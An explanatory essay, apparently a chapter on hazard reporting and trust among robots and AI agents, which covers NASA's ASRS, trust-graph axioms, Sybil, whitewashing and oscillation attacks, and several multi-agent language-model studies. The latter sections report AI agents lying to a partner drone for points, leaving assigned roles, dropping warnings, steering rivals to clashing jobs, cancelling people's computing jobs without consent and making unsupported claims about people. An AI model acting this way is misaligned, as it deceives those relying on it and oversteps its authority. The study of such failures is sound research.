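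NASA also has no authority to fix the hazards people report. In March 2026, an Air Canada plane hit a fire truck on a runway at New York's LaGuardia airport, and both pilots died. Ellis and Hicken's *‘Please do something’* (2026) found at least a dozen reports made to NASA in the previous two years about hazards at the airport. CBS News' *Pilots at LaGuardia have complained about close calls* (2026) counted at least 122 reports of ground conflicts there since 2000, at least 17 of which involved ground vehicles. Reports can take months to appear in the public database. Such reports come from busy airports across the country, so it would have been hard to tell before the crash that LaGuardia's were the most urgent.

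NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several important changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, but acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented. The problem it addresses is better documented. Fox News' *Hidden danger in cockpit surfaces as 3 in 4 pilots report 'microsleep'* describes a 2026 survey of 7,200 European pilots, in which only 37.2% said they typically report being too tired to fly and 24.2% said they fly anyway without reporting it. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation that published the survey, blames pilots' fear for their careers.

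### What would work for machines

Drone operators can already use ASRS under the same rules as pilots, and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* says bystanders can report too. People file these reports, but a robot has no licence or career to lose, so a promise of leniency cannot change what it reports unless its operator could be punished.

Operators often have a penalty to avoid. A delivery firm, for example, may keep its log of near misses private for fear of a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of its permit. A waiver of penalties could make such a firm more open about its own robots' mistakes. It would not encourage robot A to report the pothole on Mill Street, because robot A broke no rule by driving past it and has no penalty to avoid.

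The FAA's conditions would also need rewriting for fleets. One violation in five years may be a reasonable limit for a pilot, but a firm with a thousand robots could exceed it within days. Deciding which violations were inadvertent would also be harder. A robot that breaks a rule may be following software that its firm designed to save time, so a regulator would have to examine the firm's choices as well as the robot's.

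A neutral recipient would be useful even if no one fears punishment. Firms that won't show their routes to a rival might send hazard reports to a body that removes the details, much as some satellite operators will deal with the United Nations but not with SpaceX. Anonymity works well for NASA because thousands of people report every month, but if only two firms deliver on Mill Street, robot B's operator will know who reported the pothole.

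Removing names also makes it harder to pay for honest reports, since an organiser has to know whom to pay and whether four reports came from four firms or one. NASA's stamped strip suggests a partial solution. Whoever receives the reports could check who sent each one, give the sender a receipt to exchange for payment, and publish only the hazard.

NASA's ASRS can tolerate unverified reports partly because people read them before anyone acts. A false report wastes an analyst's time but does not divert a competitor's plane. Robot B may change course within a second of receiving a warning, so robot A has much more to gain by lying. A similar archive could help a city find the junctions where robots keep having near misses, but live warnings between rivals would still need payments, inspections or a second witness.

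## Limits of recommendations based on who trusts whom

Suppose a robot that B has never met tells it that Mill Street is safe. B has no score for that robot from direct experience, and no organiser is paying for honest reports. B can still ask the robots it trusts, and they can ask the robots they trust. A *trust-based recommendation* is advice formed by combining others' opinions according to who trusts whom.

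Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008), in *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, listed five properties we might expect of recommendations based on who trusts whom and proved that no system can have all five. Some systems with most of these properties stop a liar from gaining influence through fake identities, but none of these can detect whether a trusted robot is lying.

### Five reasonable requirements

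In a *trust graph*, each member is a point, and an arrow from B to C means that B trusts C. Several arrows between the same pair mean more trust. Some members, the *voters*, already have an opinion on a single question, either + or −. Here + means Mill Street is safe and − means it is not. For each member without an opinion, the system recommends +, − or 0, where 0 favours neither side.

The graph is *G* = (*N*, *V*₊, *V*₋, *E*), where *N* is the set of members, *V*₊ and *V*₋ are the sets of members who vote + and −, and *E* is the set of arrows. *R*(*G*, *s*) is the recommendation to member *s*, called the *source*. The source trusts group *X* more than group *Y*, written *X* ≻ *Y*, if its recommendation is + when everyone in *X* votes +, everyone in *Y* votes − and nobody else votes.

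| Axiom | In plain words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetry** | Names don't matter, and + and − count equally. | Renaming the members renames the recommendations in the same way. Swapping *V*₊ and *V*₋ swaps all + and − recommendations. |
| **Positive response** | One more trusted vote breaks a tie. | If *R*(*G*, *s*) is 0 or +, and *G*′ adds a new + voter *w* and an arrow from *s* to *w*, then *R*(*G*′, *s*) = +. |
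| **Independence of irrelevant stuff** | Members that the source cannot reach don't matter, nor does it matter whom a voter trusts. | Removing a member that *s* cannot reach leaves *R*(*G*, *s*) unchanged. Removing an arrow that leaves a voter changes no recommendation. |
| **Neighbourhood consensus** | A member whose trusted contacts all vote + counts as a + voter. | Suppose a non-voter *u* has at least one outgoing arrow, and all its arrows lead to + voters with no links to anyone else. Moving *u* into *V*₊ then leaves *R*(*G*, *s*) unchanged for every other non-voter *s*. |
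| **Transitivity** | Trust in groups has a consistent order. | For fixed *N*, *E* and *s*, and groups *X*, *Y* and *Z* with no members in common, *X* ≻ *Y* and *Y* ≻ *Z* imply *X* ≻ *Z*. |

### Why no system meets all five

The proof uses a small graph. The source trusts four robots in group *X*, three in group *Y* and two in group *Z*. Each *Y* robot trusts one more *Z* robot that nobody else trusts, so *Z* has five members.

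1. *X against Y.* The four *X* robots vote "safe" and the three *Y* robots vote "unsafe". Since the *Y* robots are voters, independence removes their arrows, and the three distant *Z* robots drop out. With one *X* robot missing, the votes would be three against three. Swapping the signs would then give the same picture, so symmetry requires a recommendation of 0. Adding the fourth *X* robot turns this into +, by positive response. The source therefore trusts *X* more than *Y*.
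2. *Y against Z.* The *Y* robots vote "safe" and the *Z* robots vote "unsafe". The arrows out of *Y* again don't matter, so the source has three votes for "safe" and two against. By the same reasoning, it trusts *Y* more than *Z*.
3. *X against Z.* The *Y* robots now have no opinion. Each relies on one *Z* robot that votes "unsafe", so by neighbourhood consensus each counts as an "unsafe" vote too. The source has four votes for "safe" and five against, and trusts *Z* more than *X*.

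Transitivity requires the opposite, so the five axioms contradict each other. The *Z* robots have influence only when the *Y* robots haven't seen the street for themselves and so pass on what they heard. If the *Y* robots have seen it, their own observations replace what they heard from *Z*. That seems a sensible way to treat second-hand reports, so transitivity is the natural axiom to give up.

For each axiom, Andersen and colleagues give a system that satisfies the other four:

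| Axiom dropped | System that remains | What it means for robot B |
|---|---|---|
| **Symmetry** | Always recommend + | Every street is "safe" |
| **Positive response** | Always recommend 0 | It never gets any advice |
| **Neighbourhood consensus** | Count only the votes of directly trusted members | It ignores second-hand reports |
| **Independence** | Count votes across the whole network, including those implied by a consensus | Strangers count as much as friends |
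| **Transitivity** | Follow a random walk along the arrows | It hears from distant witnesses through those it trusts |

The random walk satisfies a weaker form of transitivity, which applies only to groups whose members trust no one. The proof does not contradict this, because its *Y* robots do trust others.

The random walk is also the only system that satisfies the first four axioms and two others that replace transitivity. *Trust propagation* lets the system bypass a go-between. For example, if B has two arrows to C, and C has two arrows to others, B's arrows can go straight to those others without changing any recommendation. *Scale invariance* means that duplicating all of a member's outgoing arrows changes no recommendation, so only the relative amounts of trust matter.

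A further requirement, *no groupthink*, stops a group from sustaining a recommendation only because its members trust one another. If a group of non-voters all get the same + or − recommendation, most of the trust links leaving the group must point to members with that vote or recommendation. Otherwise a ring of robots could all be told "safe" while every outsider they trust says "unsafe". No system can meet this requirement on every directed graph, but exactly one does if all trust is mutual. It finds the smallest sets of links whose removal separates the + voters from the − voters, and recommends + or − only to members that stay connected to the same side whichever of these sets is removed.

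*Group Recommendations* (Lev and Tennenholtz, 2017) extends this approach to groups that must make a joint choice, such as a convoy that has to take one route.

### A random walk through five robots

The random-walk system bases its advice to robot B on a walk that starts at B and follows arrows at random until it reaches a voter. B's score is the probability that the walk ends at a "safe" vote minus the probability that it ends at an "unsafe" one. If the score is positive, the system recommends "safe". Each non-voter's score is the average score of the robots it trusts.

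Suppose that only robots E and F have seen Mill Street:

| Robot | Trusts | Own observation | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | C, D | None | 1/7 | Safe |
| **C** | D, E | None | 3/7 | Safe |
| **D** | B, C, F | None | −1/7 | Unsafe |
| **E** | – | Safe | 1 | – |
| **F** | – | Unsafe | −1 | – |

The scores come from three equations:

- *b* = (*c* + *d*)/2
- *c* = (*d* + 1)/2
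- *d* = (*b* + *c* − 1)/3

A walk from B reaches E first with probability 4/7 and F first with probability 3/7. Robot D trusts F directly, so it gets the opposite advice from the same two observations.

Robot B would be unwise to enter the street on such a narrow margin. The symmetry axiom treats a false all-clear and a false warning as equally bad, but a broken wheel is usually worse than a detour. Robot B could require a higher score before believing "safe", but that would violate the axiom. It would also have to guess how high to set the threshold, because the score measures how its trust is spread, not how likely the street is to be safe.

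### What false votes and false links can change

Suppose robot E wants B to hear "safe", and creates a hundred fake robots that vouch for one another and all vote "safe". Creating many identities to gain influence is a *Sybil attack*. Under a simple count of votes, "safe" would win by 101 to 1, which would mislead an agent that follows majorities, as some language-model agents do. Under the random walk, B's score stays at 1/7, because the walk can reach the fakes only through E, where it would have ended with a "safe" vote anyway.

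Andersen and colleagues call a system incentive-compatible if no group that wants a + recommendation can do better than voting + and reporting its trust links truthfully. The same must hold for a group that wants a −. The group may invent members and links, but it cannot change whom honest members trust. The random walk and the minimum-cut system for mutual trust are both incentive-compatible. A third system, in which each member follows the majority of those it trusts, is incentive-compatible if cheats cannot create loops in the graph.

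Personalised PageRank is a method for ranking web pages from one user's viewpoint. A recommendation system based on it fails because its walk continues past voters, so a voter can gain by changing its own links.

This meaning of "incentive-compatible" is much weaker than a guarantee of honest reports. If robot A wants to keep B off Mill Street, its best strategy is to vote "unsafe" whatever it saw. The result limits A's influence to the trust that others already place in it, but that can be enough to change the advice. If robot D in the example falsely claims to have seen a hole, B's score falls from 1/7 to −1/2, and the advice to B changes to "unsafe".

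Systems that score the agents themselves have more trouble with fake identities. *MeritRank* (2022) finds that three kinds of personalised score are vulnerable to Sybil attacks, although earlier work had reported all three to be tolerant of such attacks. One real connection can give every fake identity in a chain a positive score, which matters if each identity with a positive score receives some benefit. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) limits the damage that any one dishonest user can cause, but notes that its limits are too loose to discourage someone from adding many such users.

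### A street that is safe for one robot and not for another

All these systems assume that "safe" means the same thing to every agent. But robot C may have large wheels and roll over a hole that would stop robot B, so C's honest advice could still mislead B.

*A Model of a Trust-based Recommendation System on a Social Network*, by Walter, Battiston and Schweitzer, studies a similar problem with agents that recommend items such as books. Each agent has a fixed *profile* that rates every item 1 or −1. Each agent knows only some categories of items and asks its neighbours about the others. The neighbours answer or pass the question on.

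Trust along a chain is the product of the trust in each link, so a chain of three links with a trust of 0.9 each has a trust of 0.73. An agent usually follows a recommendation that arrived through a trusted chain, finds out how good it was, and adjusts its trust in the neighbour that passed it on. Trust between two agents settles near 1 if their profiles are identical and near 0 if they are opposite.

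In simulations with 100 agents and two opposite profiles, the agents' average result was close to the maximum of 1 when they used trust to choose among recommendations, and 0 when they ignored trust and chose at random. Walter and colleagues found that three conditions determine how well the system works.

A respectable average can hide poor results for agents whose preferences differ from the majority's. If 90% of agents share one profile and everyone ignores trust, the average result is 0.64. By the same formula, the majority averages 0.8 and the minority −0.8, because nine out of ten recommendations reaching the minority suit the other profile. An unusually small robot could be in that position among large ones. Trust largely solves this problem until the minority becomes too scattered for its members to reach one another through agents like themselves. In the simulations, this happened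 when the minority fell to 10%.

*Network density.* The rarer a profile is, the more links the network needs. If a fraction *n* of *N* agents share a profile, then under the published formula the network needs more than (*N* − 1)/(2*n*²) links in total. For 100 agents, that is 198 links for a profile held by half of them and 4,950 for one held by a tenth. This threshold is probably too high, because the formula compares the number of links within the group that shares the profile with the size of the whole network. Using the group's own size instead gives 98 and 450.

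Knowledge is sparse with 50 categories and two profiles, because each category has only one expert per profile. Agents still did about as well as possible when the search returned every path to an expert, but that search takes much more computation. They did worse when the search returned only one path, since that path might run through agents they distrusted. With more profiles and still only one expert per profile in each category, results dropped sharply at the same density.

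An agent learns whom to trust by following advice and seeing what happens. Bad advice about books does little harm, but a robot would have to fall into some holes before it learned whose advice to ignore. The agent also cannot tell whether an adviser is dishonest or just has different needs, because both lower its trust in the same way. Robots could avoid part of this problem by reporting measurements, such as "a hole 12 centimetres deep", and letting each receiver judge whether it can cross. Walter and colleagues study only honest agents and leave the effect of malicious ones to later work.

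### New names and one profitable lie

A liar can also exploit its past, or escape it by returning under a new name. This second tactic, called *whitewashing*, also defeats reputation scores. Making newcomers "pay their dues", as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) puts it, discourages whitewashing but can also reduce safety. A robot that finds a collapsed pavement on its first day at work may be the only witness, and nobody has reason to believe it.

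In an *oscillation* attack, an agent behaves well until others trust it, then exploits that trust by telling a profitable lie. It may repeat this. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when the attack pays for AI agents that sell services. A better reputation brings an agent more business, which increases both what it can lose and what it can steal.

For example, suppose an agent handles $1,000 of business in each period and keeps a 5% fee. It could instead steal 40% and pay $100 to start again under a new name. Ignoring the cost of good service, it would earn $50 this period by being honest and $300 by stealing. Theft is therefore more profitable unless the damage to its future business is worth more than $250. An agent that handles only $200 would earn $10 honestly and lose $20 by stealing. On this one-period comparison, theft becomes more profitable above about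 $286 of business.

A deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats would help. If the deposit is 25% of the business the agent handles, cheating becomes tempting at $1,000, not counting the cost of tying up the money. Gatta and colleagues point out that this cost makes honest work less profitable.

The same reasoning applies to hazard reports, since robot A gains more from a false warning when more robots follow its advice. A deposit, like a fine, would deter false warnings only if an inspector could detect them.

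*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying each agent to a human principal, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal. This would expose fake identities and make it harder for an agent to return under a new name. It would not prevent an oscillation attack, which needs only one genuine identity.

### When honest advisors withdraw

In *A two-level solution to fight against dishonest opinions in recommendation-based trust systems*, Abdel Wahab, Bentahar and colleagues (2020) try to improve how a system collects and combines opinions about whether to trust a particular agent, such as robot A.

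1. *Collect.* The system asks all available advisors. Each uses its records of past dealings to predict whether robot A is trustworthy, and can decline if it doubts its accuracy or has no computing power to spare.
2. *Combine.* The system gives each opinion a weight equal to the advisor's credibility, between 0 and 1, and treats the rest as uncertainty. It merges these with *Dempster–Shafer theory*, a method for combining evidence from sources of different reliability.
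3. *Update.* Advisors that agreed with the final verdict gain credibility, and those that disagreed usually lose some.

The right to decline increases the share of liars among the remaining advisors, because honest advisors withdraw when they are unsure while liars have a strong incentive to stay. If three out of ten advisors are liars and five of the seven honest ones withdraw, the liars outnumber the honest advisors by three to two.

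Weighting advice by the advisor's credibility partly solves this. Suppose one honest advisor with a credibility of 0.9 says that robot A is untrustworthy, and three liars with a credibility of 0.3 each say the opposite. Under the standard form of the combination rule, the system's belief is 0.76 for "untrustworthy" and 0.16 for "trustworthy", so the honest advisor prevails.

Abdel Wahab and colleagues say that credibility influences the verdict more than the number of advisors, but the number still matters. If seven liars, each with a starting credibility of 0.3, face one honest advisor, their verdict of "trustworthy" wins by 0.53 to 0.43. The update then raises each liar's credibility to 0.83 and lowers the honest advisor's to 0.47, because it rewards agreement with the verdict rather than with the truth. After one success, the liars would be very hard to overrule. If new identities start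 at 0.1 instead of 0.3, a liar needs 22 of them to win, which is a small obstacle where identities are easy to create.

The scheme also rewards participation by letting advisors that answer questions ask more. Under its formula, an advisor that answers ten questions can ask 21 new ones if its credibility is 1 and 11 if its credibility is 0, so a known liar can still ask more than half as many as a fully credible advisor.

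The tests used data from Epinions, a website where people reviewed products and rated other reviewers. Attackers made up 30% of advisors. The researchers compared their scheme with MET, an earlier method that searches for the best network of advisors. Lower errors are better:

| Attack | Error of the two-level scheme | Error of MET |
|---|---|---|
| **Many fake identities** | 0.05 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.06 |
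| **Honest at first, then lying** | 0.12 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.00 |
| **Re-entry under new names** | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |

The scheme did better against fake identities, although the ranges overlap, and about equally well against re-entry. It did much worse against advisors that built up credibility first. When they began to lie in the fifth round, its error jumped to 0.18 and then fell only gradually. A few bad rounds may be acceptable for product reviews, but one is enough for a robot to strand a rival's fleet.

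The results do not include how many honest advisors withdrew, so they leave open whether the scheme works when liars are in the majority.

Another study of Epinions data shows that trust links alone may reveal little about a person's ratings. In *A First Principles Approach to Trust-Based Recommendation Systems in Social Networks*, Stefanopoulos, Chatterjee and Zehmakan (2025) predicted people's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings of those a person trusted gave a mean error of 1.27, hardly better than the 1.30 from random guesses that matched the overall spread of ratings, partly because the method also guessed at random when no trusted contact had rated the item. However, methods based on trust links held up better against attacks because the links were hard to manipulate.

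### Ratings for sale at less than a cent

AI agents that buy and sell services now have public reputation registries, which show what happens when identities cost little to create. ERC-8004, a standard for listing AI agents on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and letting others rate them, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. By October, blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

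In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They flagged reviewers as probable Sybils if they could trace the first money in the reviewers' accounts to a common source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviews | Median cost of lifting a score above 90 |
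|---|---|---|---|
| **Ethereum** | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| **BNB Smart Chain** | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| **Base** | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

Shared funding does not prove that one person controls the accounts. But the largest groups of flagged reviewers also reused the same scores and labels across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

The registry does not let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate them from there. Reviewers need not show that they dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain cited neither a payment nor a task. Scores can also be very large positive or negative numbers. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, but a single additional rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to 0.

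Under the standard, users should choose reviewers they trust rather than average everyone's ratings. They still have to decide whose opinions to count, and Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for rating reviewers did not yet exist. Their study did not establish whether manipulated scores had caused any losses.

The recommended defenses against false ratings are to use the median instead of the average, require proof of a transaction, and limit the influence of each person rather than each account. The median would keep a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but it would do little against a handful of fakes, since rated agents had only two to seven ratings each on average. Proof of a transaction suits paid services better than hazard reports, because a receipt cannot show that a robot looked at the pavement on Mill Street.

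### Making fake trust expensive

Like the random walk, two recent designs start from the user's own connections, but they also put a price or a limit on what an attacker can gain.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates a service provider by tracing payments. A buyer looks at the providers it already pays, then at their other customers, and then at whom else those customers pay. A fake customer counts only if it spends real money at one of the buyer's existing providers, and the rating it can create is at most the amount it spends there.

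In a test on 813 buyers from a record of 66 million payments by AI agents, putting a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list would cost $8,259 under the best version of the trust-based method, or 20% of what those buyers had spent. It would cost $358 under an ordinary method that counts shared customers. Each method's top recommendation was the provider the buyer chose next about 23% of the time, so the extra protection barely reduced accuracy.

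Targeted attacks are cheaper. Winning over only the biggest spender would cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses, and that no honest customer has ever paid the fake provider. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a provider that serves customers well for months before cheating them. New providers get no rating until a connected customer tries them.

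Zhang and colleagues accept that some trusted agents will cheat, so their design limits the possible loss. Each trust link has a capacity in money, and a payment to a stranger has to fit within the capacity of the links that lead to that stranger. If honest agents have two links to a cheat's network, each worth $10, they can have at most $20 at risk at any time, however many fake identities the network contains. A transaction that goes well frees the capacity for later payments, while one that goes badly uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, losses stayed within the limit. However, the design needs a set of honest agents to start from.

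Robot B could apply the same idea to warnings by allowing, say, 20 minutes of detours a week in response to robots it knows only through robot C. A false warning would use up part of that allowance if B found out it was false. The limit would also apply to true warnings, so after a storm, when most warnings are true, B might use up its allowance by noon.

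## Experiments with language-model agents that hold information others need

A robot that follows a payoff table lies whenever the table rewards lying. An agent built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, instead chooses its actions by generating text in response to written instructions. Game theory can show what such an agent would gain by lying or withholding information, but not whether it will do so. Researchers have begun to test this in simulations where these agents steer drones, compete for computing time or book appointments for different people.

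### One drone that reads the map for two

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated two drones that explore a grid. Each cell is worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points, where −1 marks a hazard and the positive values mark resources. One drone, the relay, sees the whole map. The other sees none of it and depends on the relay's messages. Each round has four steps:

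1. *Assign.* A coordinator sends the relay a list of target cells and their true values.
2. *Report.* The relay passes the targets on to the second drone, with a value for each.
3. *Choose.* The second drone picks a cell and tells the relay.
4. *Take from the rest.* The relay picks one of the remaining cells and reports both choices to the coordinator.

Each run lasted four rounds and contained 16 reported values. Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reports (56.25%) were false. Between 37.5% and 75% of the reports in each run were false. The relay's most common false reports gave a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

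One round shows what the relay gained:

| True value | Reported value | Who took the cell |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0 | Relay |
| **1** | 2 | Second drone |
| **0** | 0 | Nobody |
| **−1** | −1 | Nobody |

The second drone chose first, so an honest report would have led it to take the 2 points and leave the relay with 1. Because of the lie, the relay got 2 and the second drone got 1, but their combined score was 3 either way. The same thing happened in the other three rounds of that run, so the relay finished with 8 points and the second drone with 4.

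The researchers had told both drones to maximise the team's score first and their own score second, so the experiment isn't a pure case of separate missions. In this run the relay followed both instructions, since its lies didn't lower the team's score. A delivery robot that gives no weight to its rival's results would have less reason to stop at harmless swaps, and might send the rival into a hazard. The example doesn't clearly show the relay doing this, because Huang and colleagues print the run twice and only one copy shows it reporting a hazard as worth 1.

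Some of the false reports may also have been mistakes. The frequent swaps between 1 and 2 suggest deliberate lying, because those values usually decide which drone gets the better cell. A comparison in which the relay chose first, and so had nothing to gain from lying, would have shown how often it misreported by mistake. Huang and colleagues describe the relay as free to report faithfully or to distort. If its instructions said this too, lying may have seemed to the relay like a legitimate move.

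The second drone could not check a reported value before choosing, and the setup did not punish false reports. But the coordinator knew the true values, so it could have caught every lie by comparing them with the messages the second drone received. Another drone with its own view of the map would have made peer prediction possible.

Huang and colleagues do not name the model that played the relay. Their other tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one of those tests suggests that more capable models respond more readily to incentives. In a simulated warehouse, a packing robot lost points while it waited for a slower robot to fetch items. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its assigned role and fetched items itself in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o mini never did. A model that doesn't respond to incentives probably wouldn't lie for points either, although leaving a role is not the same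 as lying.

### Warnings that disappear along a chain

A warning can also get lost when no agent is competing with the receiver. In another test by Huang and colleagues, three agents turned a technical report on a product into an advertisement. An engineer summarised the report, a designer wrote the advertisement from the summary, and a product manager polished it. The designer and product manager each saw only the previous agent's text.

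According to one report, a phone resisted fresh water but was not suitable for the beach or the pool. The engineer kept a version of this warning. The designer dropped it and recommended the phone to "adventure seekers", and the manager left the claim mostly unchanged.

The researchers tested five products three times each and had another model, GPT-5, score the distortion from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (fabricated). The products' average scores ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. Of 61 distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, three were misrepresentations and two were fabrications.

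An advertisement designer has an obvious reason to leave out drawbacks, so a neutral relay would probably distort less. But a receiver that checked only whether each statement was true would have missed more than half of these distortions. Robot B has the same problem when a neighbour describes Mill Street accurately but leaves out the pothole.

### Deferring to majorities and to experts

Huang and colleagues also studied how agents weigh conflicting reports. In one test, ten agents judged a false news story about a revolutionary battery. Seven of them searched popular outlets, where the story was spreading. The other three checked specialist sources and found that the scientists behind the battery had retracted their paper. After five rounds of discussion, a separate agent gave the verdict, and it declared the story true in six of ten runs.

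Huang and colleagues suggest that this agent may have yielded to the majority, but their records fit that explanation poorly. Before four of the six wrong verdicts, more judgments had called the story fake than true. In another run, the final agent correctly rejected the story even though most judgments had called it true. The story's popularity or the arguments may have mattered more than the number of agents on each side.

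A second test provides better evidence, because the researchers varied which side had the majority. Ten agents debated how to repair an overheating phone. The analysts relied on customer reviews and argued for slowing the processor, which was the wrong remedy. The engineers had found a software fault and argued for fixing it. A moderator, who initially preferred one of the remedies, made the final choice.

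| Majority | Moderator's initial preference | Wrong final choices |
|---|---|---|
| **7 analysts, 3 engineers** | Wrong remedy | 2 of 4 |
| **7 analysts, 3 engineers** | Right remedy | 4 of 4 |
| **3 analysts, 7 engineers** | Wrong remedy | 1 of 4 |
| **3 analysts, 7 engineers** | Right remedy | 0 of 4 |

The moderator chose wrongly in six of eight runs when analysts were in the majority, and in one of eight when engineers were. Each row has only four runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The moderator's worse results when it started on the right side, for example, are probably due to chance. But the overall pattern suggests that several colluding neighbours could mislead a robot by giving it the same false warning.

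Authority had a much stronger effect. Five agents handled a medical case in turn. The second recommended the treatment in the clinical guidelines. The third played a senior clinician whom the researchers had made biased, and recommended a worse treatment. The fourth checked the plan for errors, and the fifth made the decision.

When the instructions did not mention the clinician's status, the final decision was right in all ten runs. In another ten runs, the last two agents' instructions described the clinician as highly experienced but added that authorities can be wrong, and the final decision was wrong every time. The clinical details were identical in all twenty runs, so the description of the clinician must explain the difference, although one case cannot show how often this would happen in others.

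A high reputation score is a similar label, and an agent can earn one honestly before it starts to lie. The trust axioms let an agent replace what it hears from others with its own opinion, but that offers little protection here because the label changed the checking agent's own opinion.

### Sending competitors to the same job

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied advice between agents that compete for work. Five agents run on a limited supply of energy. Generating text uses energy, and larger models use more for the same amount of text. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and an agent that runs out shuts down until another agent donates some. If several agents answer the same question correctly, they split the reward, so each agent gains when the others answer different questions.

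Each run lasts up to 30 days, with 12 jobs available each day. Every morning, each active agent recommends an action for every agent, including itself. All active agents see the recommendations, then privately choose their own actions. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total, and ran each version five times.

Agents with the competitive goal were more likely than agents with the cooperative goal to recommend one job to several others while avoiding it themselves. They also followed their own recommendations more often. When agents departed from their own plans, neither goal made them consistently more likely to take someone else's advice.

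The clashing recommendations look self-serving, but donations may explain part of the difference between the competitive and cooperative goals. Agents with the cooperative goal often donated energy to those that had shut down, and an agent that follows advice to donate can't clash with anyone over a job. Donations may also explain part of the difference in actual clashes, which averaged 12.8 per run with the competitive goal and 8.6 with the cooperative one.

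When the researchers removed the recommendations, clashes rose to about 21 per run under both goals. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the discussion helps agents coordinate, which would mean that even competitors' advice is useful. The discussion's effect is probably smaller than this increase, because agents that skipped it saved energy and stayed active longer. Under the competitive goal, an average of 4.4 agents were active each day instead of 3.6, so there were more agents to clash. In a variant where all five agents stayed active throughout, they clashed 19 to 20 times per run even with the discussion.

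Open attacks were rare. In one variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone, but this used up its turn. Only one agent did this, four times in all, and only when it had the competitive goal. An agent loses less by giving misleading advice, because it can still work that day.

A shared goal did not leave the group better off either. Cooperative agents gave most of their donations to the two largest models, which used energy fastest, and none of the five models earned as much as it spent. With the competitive goal, the three smallest models all earned more than they spent. All five were small open models (Gemma4-E4B, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B), and larger ones may behave differently.

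### A separate agent for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to testing agents with separate missions. Each agent acted for a different person and had its own goal, with no common goal, and the agents shared a resource too small to satisfy everyone. The study compared these teams with a single coordinator that acted for all the people. It covered 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-5.6 terra, and Qwen3.8-max.

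The table gives results for the two Claude models when separate agents could message one another:

| Shared resource | Measure | Opus 5: separate agents | Opus 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers** | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| **Queue for adding code before a deadline** | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
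| **Fully booked clinic** | Urgent patients seen on time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In a fourth setting, assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Part of the loss came from information that never reached the right agent. Some of the clinic's patients gave all the facts about their condition in one call, while for others the facts arrived over several calls. When the facts came in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's separate agents succeeded in 92.8% of cases and its coordinator in 96.8%. When they came over several calls, the separate agents' success rate fell to 56.9% and the coordinator's to 92.6%.

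But agents also failed to use what they knew. Of the patients whose facts were scattered among agents, Opus 5 failed to book some in time. In 80% of these failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In 57% of them, the agent handling the booking had all the facts when it last acted.

Messages between agents helped in some settings but not all. Without them, the teams sharing a computing budget achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 did better without direct messages, at 81.0% against 69.5% with them in comparable runs. The clinic's agents could all read the same patient notes and calendar, which may have been enough for them to coordinate.

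Larger teams also stalled. As the number of researchers rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when three agents had to divide three tasks, two of them badly paid. In all three runs, the agents ran out of time with work still unclaimed.

Some agents overruled others by cancelling or cutting back people's computing jobs without consent. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it, though the people whose jobs were cancelled could still be worse off.

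Agents also often made false statements. In the meal and trip scenarios, 58% of Opus 5's runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's included at least one claim about a person that the agent's own information did not support. Another copy of Opus 5 identified these claims, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human ones. The researchers also did not establish that the false claims caused the poor results.

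These models are much newer than the ones Huang and colleagues name, although Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. Paliskara and colleagues did not repeat the drone experiment, so their results do not show whether a stronger model acting as the relay would lie more or less.

### What reduced the loss

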